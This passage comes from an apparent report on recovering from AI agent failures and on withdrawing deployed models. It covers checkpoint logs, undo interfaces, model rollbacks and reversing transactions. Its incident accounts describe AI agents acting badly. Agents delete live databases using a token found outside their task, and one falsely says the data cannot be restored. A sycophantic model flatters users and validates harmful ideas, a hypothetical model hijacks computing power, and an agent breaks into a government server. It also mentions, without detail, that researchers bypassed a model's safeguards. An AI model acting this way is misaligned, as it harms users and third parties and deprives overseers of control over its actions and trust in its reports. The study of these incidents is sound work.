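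*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes several systems designed for this problem. One of them, ACRFence, keeps a log of irreversible effects that survives when the agent goes back to a checkpoint. If the restored agent reaches a payment it has already made, ACRFence either gives it the recorded result or treats what follows as a separate branch of the work. It also guards against the agent reusing permissions that the rollback restored. For example, if the user approved a single payment of $500, a checkpoint from before the payment might still show that approval as unused.

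The log helps only if someone has correctly marked the payment as irreversible. Another system, Planarian, saves local files and records a compensating action for each change elsewhere, but it depends on those actions being available and succeeding. In either case, the outside provider decides what a refund or cancellation does.

The agent may also be unable to tell whether it has paid. If the connection fails after it sends the request, the agent gets an error message, but the venue may still have received the money. *Evidence-Guided Recovery* warns against treating such an error as proof that nothing happened. The operator can't fix this just by keeping better records, because only the payment service has a record of whether it processed the request.

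When the outcome of an action is unknown, the system in *Agent libOS* (2026) won't repeat the action automatically until it has enough evidence of what happened, perhaps from the provider's records. Any compensation needs its own authorisation. The venue might give the date to someone else while the agent waits to find out whether it has paid. For most payments, this delay seems a better risk than charging a customer twice, but an agent ordering urgent medicine might reasonably send a second order and cancel the duplicate later.

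### Two deleted databases

Two widely reported incidents show how much recovery depends on people and systems outside the agent. The first is the Replit deletion that Jason Lemkin reported in July 2025. Then, in April 2026, Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, reported that a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted the company's live database in a single call to its hosting provider, Railway.

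| | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent deleted | Records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies | Customers' live data, along with the backups stored beside it |
| What brought the data back | Replit's checkpoints | Copies that Railway held separately |
| What the agent got wrong | It said that nobody could restore the data | It assumed that the deletion would affect only a test environment |

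Lemkin tried the restoration and found that the agent's statement was false. If he had believed it, he might have rebuilt the database by hand and perhaps overwritten what remained. A language model can make a confident statement about backups without checking any, so the storage system's list of saved copies is better evidence. PocketOS's agent was wrong about what it was deleting, rather than about what it could recover. The two errors had a similar cause, since neither agent had checked its assumptions before relying on them.

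The PocketOS case is more worrying because a single access token, which the agent had found in a file unrelated to its task, gave it access to both the data and the nearest backups. Crane's most recent separate backup was three months old, so PocketOS faced losing three months of data until Railway recovered it. Because a backup gives little protection against an agent that can delete it along with the original, the hotel should keep its copies of the booking table under a separate account that the agent can't use.

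The deleted records at PocketOS also affected people before anyone restored them. Customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings, and Crane spent a day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Simply restoring the records afterwards could erase whatever the firms had arranged in the meantime, as in Waghmare and Sufi's tests.

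### What an undo button promises

Research on agents still rarely covers recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information from one session to the next. Only 27, about 6%, offered any mechanism for rolling back decisions that stored information had affected. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information became corrupted, or what resources recovery required.

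Ding and colleagues call these numbers scoping estimates because they chose the works through particular searches and did not attempt a complete count. But they deliberately searched for work on rollback, which makes the low number harder to dismiss. Rollback has become more common since 2023, and the AgentRewind tests on 50 failed runs are close to the kind of measurement the survey found missing. However, those tests measure whether an agent can finish a coding task after going back, not whether a hotel can clear a false fact from its agent's memory and correct the messages based on it.

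Commercial software can make actions look more reversible than they are. Email programs that offer to "undo" sending usually hold the message for a few seconds and cancel it if the user objects in time. This delay is useful, but the word "undo" on an agent's control panel could lead a manager to think she can recall an email an hour later.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, an interface designed to avoid this misunderstanding. TaskVM marks each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible. Before a rollback, it shows the user which steps it can restore and which effects it can't automatically offset, and it locks the irreversible actions. The user can also list things that must not change, such as a flight already booked. A separate model checks the screen to confirm that they haven't changed, so the agent isn't the only check on its own work.

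In automated tests, TaskVM restored the protected earlier state in four of the six trials that required it. Two simpler agents did so in none of their eight trials because they had no restore function. TaskVM also met all the requirements in 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for the better of the two, but took over twice as long. Two failures in six attempts would be hard to accept in an undo function, though there were too few trials to show how reliable TaskVM's recovery would be in ordinary use.

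Yang and colleagues then asked 37 people to compare TaskVM with a chat interface. To isolate the effect of the interface, they replayed recorded work so that both versions led to the same outcomes. People felt more in control of recovery with TaskVM and trusted it more. That may be justified if the interface accurately shows what they can undo. But the result also means an interface can raise trust without improving what the agent achieves, and a vendor could get a similar effect from a reassuring button that does very little.

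More specific labels would make this harder. For the dinner, an accurate control panel might list "change the calendar entry", "send a correction to 40 guests" and "ask the venue for a refund, less $50". The manager could then see that only the first removes the mistake, and that the other two need other people's attention or agreement. She might also decide to phone a guest who has already bought a train ticket, a step that no undo function would include.

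## Withdrawing or reverting a deployed model

If the hotel's agent sent false cancellations because of a fault in the underlying model, other businesses using that model may have the same problem. Only the developer can repair it, because most customers reach the model over the internet and get whatever version the developer supplies. But withdrawing a model, sometimes without warning, also takes away something people may have come to rely on.

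### What a developer can change

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out the changes a developer can make after releasing a model, drawing on how security teams respond to computer break-ins. The paper mainly addresses catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, but the same measures suit smaller faults. The hotel examples here are illustrations.

| Measure | Examples | Hotel example |
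|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block some users, or keep access only for an approved list | Only hotels that check every message keep the model |
| Limit frequency | Cap prompts per hour or the number of applications | Each hotel may make 20 requests an hour |
| Limit capabilities or features | Filter outputs, or train the model away from a behaviour | A filter stops any message that cancels a booking |
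| Limit uses | Prohibit high-stakes uses, or cut off access to tools | The model may draft messages but not send them |
| Shut down | Take the model off the market, cut its power or delete it | No hotel can use the model |

Attempts to remove a capability from a model may not succeed. O'Brien and colleagues note that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing its ability to produce them, so someone who finds the right wording may still get them. They treat restoring an earlier version mainly as a fallback for customers who would otherwise lose service, with ordinary software and human staff as other fallbacks.

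### Four phases of a response

O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for acting, agrees fallbacks with customers and decides who has authority to act. That authority could be shared, as at Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. During monitoring, the developer repeatedly tests the released model and checks usage logs, users' complaints and news reports. Staff then separate real incidents from false alarms.

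Execution means containing the problem and then fixing its cause. If a user has designed a pathogen with the model's help, the developer can close the account. Closing the account won't contain a design that is already circulating, but restricting everyone else's access may prevent another one. During follow-up, the developer decides whether to restore service, compensates customers and investigates why nobody caught the fault earlier.

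A hypothetical case shows how the phases fit together. At one in the morning, one copy of a model starts hijacking other customers' requests to get more computing power. Once users have marked 3% of all responses as unsatisfactory, software suspends everyone except a few essential customers. By five, the security team has concluded that someone or something has hacked the service. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader shuts the model down on her own authority. The company later finds that the model itself was responsible, and it won't restore any earlier model until it knows whether that model would do the same.

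The 3% limit in this case is less strict than it looks. Users see only about a tenth of the faulty responses, because software handles the rest. Even if they reported every one they saw, the limit would take effect only when 30% of all responses were wrong.

Few of these arrangements appeared in companies' public promises at the time. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) examined the voluntary commitments leading developers made in July 2023 and found gaps in monitoring and incident response after release.

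### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI adjusts its models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also included changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

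OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The later account is more useful to other developers because it suggests that checking changes one at a time would not have been enough.

Before the launch, several expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though none specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but no test in its release process measured it. The tests it ran looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI launched the update because of these results, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

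Users' approval was particularly misleading because people often like flattery. OpenAI had both trained and judged the model partly on ratings, so a larger trial would probably not have helped, as in Lonkar's simulations of generous evaluators. OpenAI had a suitable standard to test against. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its published specification for model behaviour had a section against sycophancy.

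By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage data and complaints that something was wrong. VentureBeat (2025) reported that users had seen the model support delusions and destructive ideas. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version. This took about 24 hours because the company had to keep the service stable, and it was complete roughly five days after the update first reached users.

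The reversal did nothing for people who had already taken the model's advice. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. Someone who was really ill could have received the same reply before the reversal and would still have had it afterward.

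Nobody knows how many people acted on such advice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even one in 100,000 would be 5,000 people. In its two accounts, OpenAI did not describe any attempt to contact those affected. Finding them would have meant searching private conversations, but the company could have shown a warning to everyone who had used ChatGPT that weekend. Many would have found it irrelevant, but that seems a minor drawback compared with the benefit of reaching the person with the eating disorder.

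OpenAI changed its release process. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behavioural faults block a launch even when it could not measure them precisely, and to announce even subtle updates. Announcing updates should help people detect faults sooner, since users who know a model has changed are more likely to recognise a new fault.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a government order, although it did not think the model needed withdrawing. It had released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit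 one.

After learning of Amazon's report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, gave no details of the security concern and applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

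The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately.

Willison (2026), a programmer, sent the model a request about once a minute that evening and lost access at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the order arrived. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites an unnamed source who claimed that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. If so, either the 90 minutes started well after the order arrived or some access continued past the deadline.

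The error message Willison received included advice to use Opus 4.8, an older model that Anthropic kept running. A person can follow that advice in seconds, but an agent in the middle of a job would stop unless its programmer had planned for the error. A hotel's agent, for example, might stop after cancelling a guest's room but before booking the replacement.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that customers in both industries were frustrated. Some wanted the models to find and repair security flaws, so the suspension also held back defensive work. Customers who had upgraded since the launch could get a partial refund if they cancelled before 20 June, according to Happy Mag's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch*.

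VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, which relied partly on forum posts, reported that some American customers were still waiting for refunds, while customers in the European Union had more success because EU law gave them 14 days to cancel. A subscription refund also doesn't compensate customers for interrupted work.

The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, about 18 days after the suspension began. Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and responses. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, which made the restored model slightly less useful. Anthropic had Opus 4.8 answer the blocked requests.

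It is doubtful that the suspension prevented any harm. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, attackers lost little when Fable was suspended. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government may have had evidence it did not publish. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which doesn't identify a particular danger.

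A better defence of the suspension is that officials could not know at first how serious the bypass was, and that pausing a three-day-old model disrupts relatively little. That would justify a few days of testing more easily than 18. It would also justify a narrower order, if Anthropic had been able to carry one out.

### What developers have adopted

By 2026, developers were using many of the measures O'Brien and colleagues had listed. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to approved partners, directed customers to an older model, offered refunds, and had government researchers test the new safeguards. It also announced a team to watch around the clock for reports of bypasses.

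Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how serious a bypass is. The scale rates a bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily others could find the technique. Amazon's discovery would probably have scored low on the first measure. A shared scale might have led to a narrower response if officials had accepted it.

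OpenAI had an earlier version of GPT-4o ready to restore and published two reviews of what went wrong. It later built Control Room to stop research jobs. This does not prove that either company followed O'Brien and colleagues, since security teams already worked in similar ways. Neither company described rehearsing a withdrawal with its customers, and Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, which suggests that it had not prepared for an order of this kind.

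### People who rely on a model

A model becomes harder to withdraw as people come to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days, before many other products relied on them. They expect developers to become more reluctant to withdraw models as those models gain users and are used for more sensitive work.

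In the earlier two-period example, withdrawing a harmful system is worthwhile only if it costs less than 30, the loss from another harmful period. Suppose withdrawal costs 5 at launch and 5 more with each month that customers build on the system. After three months it costs 20, and withdrawing is still worthwhile. After six months it costs 35, so an operator comparing it with one more harmful period would leave the system running. The fault is equally bad in both cases, but in the second it is found after withdrawal has become too expensive. This is a form of Collingridge's dilemma, in which a technology's harms become clear only once the technology is hard to change.

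OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. GPT-4o had been available there for over a year, and many users protested. Some missed a model whose behavior suited their work, and others said they had lost a companion. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

The protests show a loss that ordinary fallbacks don't address, though not how many people suffered, because those who cared most were the most likely to post. A newer model can answer the same questions, but it isn't the one a lonely person had got used to talking to. OpenAI had recognised in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year before. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of its release process.

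Users' wishes are an uncertain guide here. The April update was popular in trials partly because it pleased people in ways that could harm them, and users may demand a model's return for the same reason. But suddenly losing a model can hurt even someone who relies on it in an unhealthy way. A developer retiring a model to save money or simplify its products has little excuse for not giving notice. If a model is encouraging people to starve themselves, the developer should withdraw it at once and offer help to those who lose access.

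Commercial pressures can also make withdrawal harder. A developer whose contract guarantees constant service may restore a dangerous model too soon, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions for emergencies. They also worry that a cautious developer will lose customers to a careless one. Among other measures, they suggest a mutual fund, like those shipowners use, to cover part of a member's losses when it has to withdraw a model. The fund would need rules to stop developers from relying on it to cover losses from hasty launches.

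### When the earlier version no longer fits

Lonkar describes an agent's configuration as six parts: the model, its prompts and policies, its memory, its tools, the logic that coordinates them and the constraints on what it may do. If the hotel has an old and a new version of each, there are 64 possible combinations (2⁶), and it may have run only two of them. A developer that restores only the old model gives the hotel a third combination that nobody has tested.

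The old model might be unable to use a booking tool that the hotel installed last month. It might also accept less text at once, too little to fit the hotel's longer instructions. Restoring all six parts avoids these mismatches, but then the agent's memory no longer includes last week's arrangements with guests.

Keeping the newer memory is also risky because the faulty model may have written some of it. OpenAI had seen cases where users' saved memories made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened generally. If ChatGPT had saved a note during that April weekend that a user was right to stop seeing her doctor, the restored model could have treated it as fact. A careful reversal would keep the memory but mark whatever the faulty version wrote so a person or another system could check it.

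The older version may also be less safe. It may lack protections the developer added later, or it may share the fault that led to the withdrawal. In the invented hijacking case, the company rightly left its customers without any of its models until it had tested the earlier ones.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Everything described so far depends on the developer controlling access to the model. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. After publishing the weights, a developer can release a corrected version and ask people to delete the old one, but it cannot force them to. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude openly released models from their framework, since the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. A developer also loses control if the weights are stolen, or if it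 shares them with a business partner who refuses to cooperate.

Cloud companies offer a partial remedy because most large deployments run on their computers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies could help identify who is running a dangerous model and shut it down. This could stop a service with a million users, but it would not prevent all misuse, because some kinds require only one copy running on somebody's own machine.

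Released weights can force another company to withdraw its model. In a second hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a powerful model leaks and people use it to devise attacks on a competitor's filters. The competitor can't repair its filters quickly enough and fears that attackers will also break into its approved customers' accounts, so it removes its model completely.

On the other hand, users of released weights can't lose their model because of a developer's commercial decision or an order to cut off access. A hotel running a downloaded model on its own computers would have noticed nothing on the evening of 12 June. For most models, this independence may be worth more than the power to recall them. For models that could help someone cause a catastrophe, publishing the weights is much like the irrevocable launch in the two-period example, and there is a strong case for learning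 more first. A developer could offer such a model online for a year before deciding. That would reveal many ordinary faults, but not what people could do after retraining the model.

### What a tested withdrawal plan would contain

A plan for withdrawing a model needs testing, just as a backup does, because the people who wrote the plan may have overlooked something. The tests below are suggestions for a developer and a customer such as the hotel.

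| What to settle in advance | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The threshold for acting, and who may act at night | Send that person a practice alert at 3 a.m. and time the response |
| Which users, uses and tools the developer can cut off separately | Block a test group and check that others still have service |
| A complete earlier configuration that does not share the fault | Run it each month with the current tools and a copy of current records |
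| What happens to unfinished jobs | Interrupt practice jobs between steps |
| Which model, software or staff will take over | Have the receptionists manage bookings without the agent for a morning |
| Whom to tell first, and what refunds or other payments to offer | Send a practice notice and count how many customers receive it |
| How to find people the faulty version affected | Try to list everyone the agent wrote to on one day |
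| What evidence would justify restoring the model, and who outside the company will check it | Ask the outside checker to review a past incident |

The morning without the agent is probably the hotel's most valuable test. It keeps the receptionists in practice and shows what the hotel would lose by withdrawing the agent, before anyone has to decide whether to do so. If the receptionists can handle only half the bookings, the manager can hire someone or rely less on the agent.

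Small customers can't do all of this, and the developer should do most of it for them, since only the developer can block groups of users or keep an old model available. O'Brien and colleagues propose that contracts require fallbacks, with priority for customers whose loss of service could endanger people. For instance, the operator of an emergency telephone line should have trained staff ready to take over before it connects a model.

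A fallback does not help if people cannot take over in time. In such cases, it may be safer to limit the model's involvement from the start, and O'Brien and colleagues give the decision to launch a nuclear weapon as a possible example. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital that wants an agent to adjust drug doses overnight. If the nurses on duty could not safely take over within minutes of losing the model, the hospital should not give the agent the task.

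## Repairing harm to the people affected

A well-prepared hotel could switch off its agent, hand the work to its receptionists and correct the booking table within an hour, but this wouldn't help a customer who has already paid for a second room. Suppose the agent had also written to a business traveller's employer, saying that the traveller had left without paying her bill. The hotel's accounts show that she paid, but her employer doesn't see them.

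The hotel still has to find the people affected, tell them, stop any continuing effects, correct what the agent told others, compensate people for their losses and take responsibility for the wrong. A manager won't always follow that order, since she should stop a continuing effect as soon as she knows about it. But she can't warn or pay someone she hasn't found.

### Finding and telling people

The hotel's log of sent messages lists the 200 customers, but not their relatives or the traveller who lost the last room at another hotel. The customers could tell their relatives, but nobody is likely to trace the traveller.

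The search is harder when an AI system's output is stored unlabelled among other records. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs had no way to identify which records its staff had created with AI. If someone discovered a fault in one of its chat tools, the department could not list the patients whose notes might contain the error. Labelling each record when staff create it would take very little effort, but adding the labels years later may be impossible.

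Notifying an affected organisation can take a long time even when it is easy to find. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released to parliament, to reconstruct what followed. Dates below are Australian, so the agent got in on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in California.

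| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the website | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness the agent used | 88 |
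| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national security officials know | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

The agent, which lacked a public model's usual safeguards, was researching medical spending in an internal test. It found a way to run commands on the server, and it read parts of some internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister described the impact as relatively minor.

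The 29 days between OpenAI's record of the incident and its email are the hardest part of the delay to defend. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts." But a first notice doesn't need all the facts, so OpenAI could have told the agency that a model seemed to have entered the server, explained how, and promised more detail later. While OpenAI waited, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it.

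The government was slow too. OpenAI wrote at 2:42 a.m. to a mailbox where the public reports security problems, and the agency's staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to this way of giving notice, reasonably, since a phone call to a named official would have been quicker. But he also said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

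A government taskforce is examining the incident, including whether anyone committed an offence. It does not appear to have published findings by the start of December, and the released documents are only correspondence. In September the deputy prime minister said that the agent's contact with three other websites seemed "entirely normal," but according to a later timeline in those documents, the agent had tried and failed to obtain non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before trying Medicare.

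### Stopping effects that continue

A false record can keep causing harm after the agent that wrote it has stopped. If a hotel's agent wrongly listed a sales manager as a guest who doesn't pay, and a booking site copied the list, a hotel in another city may refuse her a room next month. The first hotel has to correct its own list and ask everyone who copied it to do the same.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the harm done when repair comes too late. This automated system for recovering welfare overpayments used a simple central rule, which took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Her tax record showed A$26,000, which the system treated as A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights, so she appeared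 to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

If she couldn't explain the difference, the government recorded a debt and could take the money from her later benefits, tax refund or bank account. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) reports that the government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

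The scheme began in about July 2015. A royal commission later concluded that its unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017, but the government kept it going until November 2019. A tribunal had repeatedly rejected the averaging method in individual cases, and the government went on using it against everyone else, so better monitoring would not have helped much during those last three years.

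Individual appeals can fail to repair the harm when an agent makes the same mistake with many people. If a hotel's agent wrongly cancels 200 bookings and messages the customers, a receptionist might apologise to the first caller, restore his booking and go back to work while the other 199 act on the message. After one successful complaint, the hotel should suspend every action that might have the same cause until someone has checked.

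### Correcting what others were told

The hotel can send the sales manager's employer a correction within the hour. Psychologists have studied how well such corrections work. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Participants generally remembered the correction, but many still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. They did so less often when the correction also supplied another cause.

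*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that, on average, a correction removed most of the false information's influence. The remaining influence was a correlation of 0.05, barely distinguishable from zero. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the error, and worse after a delay or when people had heard the false claim several times or from a source they trusted.

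Opinions about a person may be harder to correct than beliefs about a fact. In *Belief Echoes* (2016), Thorson showed people a false claim about a political candidate and corrected it immediately. Readers accepted the correction but still thought less of the candidate. The sales manager's employer could likewise believe that she had paid but remain slightly wary of sending her to meet a client.

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) tested more than 10,000 people on 52 political issues and found no reliable sign that correcting a false belief strengthens it. The hotel therefore has little reason to stay silent. It should write quickly, in its own name, and explain what happened, for example that its software confused two guests' bills. It should write only to people who received the accusation, because a notice to the whole company would spread it to colleagues who had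 never heard it.

These experiments mostly used invented stories or brief texts, and people answered soon after reading them. The results don't show what an employer will think six months later, when choosing whom to promote.

Robodebt left a public accusation to correct. Ministers had talked about welfare cheats, and the royal commission found that one minister's use of the media had undermined the credibility of people's complaints. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* reports that a first court settlement in 2021 included declarations that some of the decisions had not been valid. Such declarations correct the official record, but they do not reach every neighbour or relative who believed the person had cheated.

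### Reversing transactions between strangers

Returning someone's money is easier than restoring their reputation, and several institutions already reverse transactions between strangers. The table compares two of them with a rule of US contract law.

| | Disputed credit card payment | Clearly erroneous share trade | Error made with an electronic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | The cardholder | A broker in the trade, or the exchange itself | The individual who made the error |
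| Time limit | By law, 60 days from the first statement showing the charge | Usually 30 minutes from the trade | Promptly after learning of the error |
| Who decides | The card issuer first, then the card network if the banks disagree | An exchange official, with an appeal to a panel | The parties, or a court if they disagree |
| Who bears the loss | Often the merchant, sometimes the issuer. The cardholder pays at most $50 for unauthorised use | The other side loses its bargain if the exchange cancels, and the side that erred pays if it doesn't | The business loses the sale but gets its goods back |

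These card rules come from US federal law, and card networks often allow more time. The rules protect buyers well against thieves and merchants who don't deliver. They fit agents less well because a payment is unauthorised only if whoever made it had no authority, real or apparent, to use the card. If a man gives his agent a card and it books the wrong week, the bank may well conclude that he authorised the payment. He would probably also struggle to claim non-delivery, because the merchant supplied what the agent ordered.

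US stock exchanges cancel trades only when the price was far from the market price. The usual thresholds are 10% for shares up to $25, 5% up to $50 and 3% above that, with wider limits when an event affects many stocks. Exchanges now use these thresholds mainly for trades that automatic price limits don't cover. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a trading firm, bought and sold shares in about 150 companies for 45 minutes. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of those stocks, where prices had moved at least 30%. Knight lost over $460 million and soon needed a rescue.

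That outcome was harsh on Knight, but it protected the strangers who had traded with the firm at ordinary prices and gave other firms a strong reason to test their software. Cancelling every trade would have harmed anyone who had already resold the shares.

The third rule comes from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that every US state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under this law, an electronic agent can be any program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Maine's version, in the Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes*, lets an individual avoid the effect of an error made in dealing with a business's electronic agent if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly tell the business about the error, take reasonable steps to return what arrived,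 and not have benefited from it.

Suppose a guest types "10 nights" instead of "1 night" and the hotel's AI agent books it without asking her to confirm. She can undo the booking if she tells the hotel as soon as she notices. This puts the loss on the hotel, which could easily have prevented it with a confirmation screen. The hotel can't remove this protection in its terms and conditions, at least where local law matches the District of Columbia's, which Justia publishes as *Section 28-4909*.

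But the rule covers only mistakes made by a person. If the guest's agent books ten nights, or the hotel's agent cancels her room, she has to rely on the contract and the ordinary law of mistake. None of the three arrangements gives standing to the traveller who was turned away because the room looked booked.

### A rollback system for agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending such arrangements to agents generally. Its "rollback infrastructure" would include ways to void or undo an agent's actions and a way for people to request this. Banks already void fraudulent payments and social media companies take down posts, so part of the work would be making existing systems easier to use and able to handle far more requests.

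Chan and colleagues describe three uses of rollback. The first is reversing mistakes, such as wrong payments by an agent that malfunctioned or was hijacked. The second is limiting contagion between agents. If one agent sends others a message that takes control of them, the operator of the messaging system could withdraw it before more agents read it. The third is encouraging trade between parties who don't trust each other. Two users might let their agents make a deal on condition that an independent monitor reverses it if one agent manipulated the other.

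Once outsiders have read leaked information, the leak can't be undone and may need compensation instead. Chan and colleagues accept this for physical harm, but they include an agent's leak of sensitive information among the mistakes that standard procedures could undo.

The ability to roll back changes to its own files is useful to a company even if few other organisations adopt rollback. But reversing a payment to a stranger requires the stranger's bank to cooperate, and the stranger may have good reasons to refuse.

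An online merchant may struggle to predict demand if buyers undo their orders at highly variable rates. A hotel that always loses 10% of its bookings can accept a few extra, but it can't plan if it loses none on most days and half on the day a popular AI model misreads dates. Share trading offers some evidence for this concern. After prices collapsed for a few minutes on 6 May 2010, exchanges cancelled trades made at prices more than 60% away from those just before the fall. Staff of the two US market regulators reported in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* that uncertainty about which trades would stand could make firms less willing to trade.

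A short, fixed deadline for reversing purchases would help merchants. A hotel could hold the money separately for 24 hours, then treat the booking as final. Buyers who notice an error on the second day would be too late to reverse it, so the deadline would need to be longer for purchases that people rarely check.

False claims are another problem, which Chan and colleagues raise only as an open question about abuse. Suppose that in every 100 purchases, the agent gets 1 wrong and the buyer changes his mind about another 3. If one of those 3 buyers blames the agent, half of all claims will be false. The merchant can't see what the buyer told his agent, and the buyer could alter a log he keeps himself.

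An independent company could store the instructions and show them only in a dispute. Chan and colleagues suggest a related arrangement, in which each agent's actions link to an identifiable person or firm whose identity a trusted intermediary keeps private. That would make repeated false claims easier to spot, but it wouldn't settle honest disagreements over an instruction like "book somewhere nice near the station."

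### Whether insurance keeps people careful

Easy reversal may also create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the consequences. Chan and colleagues worry that developers would put less effort into oversight and users would stop watching their agents, leaving the cost with whoever operates the rollback system. They suggest offering rollback on insurance terms, with a premium and perhaps a deductible (the first part of the loss, which the user pays) or a co-payment (a share of each loss).

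Whether this works depends on the size of the share. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 purchases of $100 a year. Without supervision, 20 are wrong and the full price is lost each time. Supervision costs the user $600 in time and reduces the errors to 5. It is worth doing, because it brings the total cost from $2,000 down to $1,100. The user, however, looks only at what she pays herself, leaving aside the premium:

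| Terms | Pays without supervising | Pays if she supervises | Will she supervise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free rollback | $0 | $600 | No |
| 20% co-payment | $400 | $700 | No |
| 50% co-payment | $1,000 | $850 | Yes |
| $500 yearly deductible | $500 | $1,100 | No |
| $1,500 yearly deductible | $1,500 | $1,100 | Yes |

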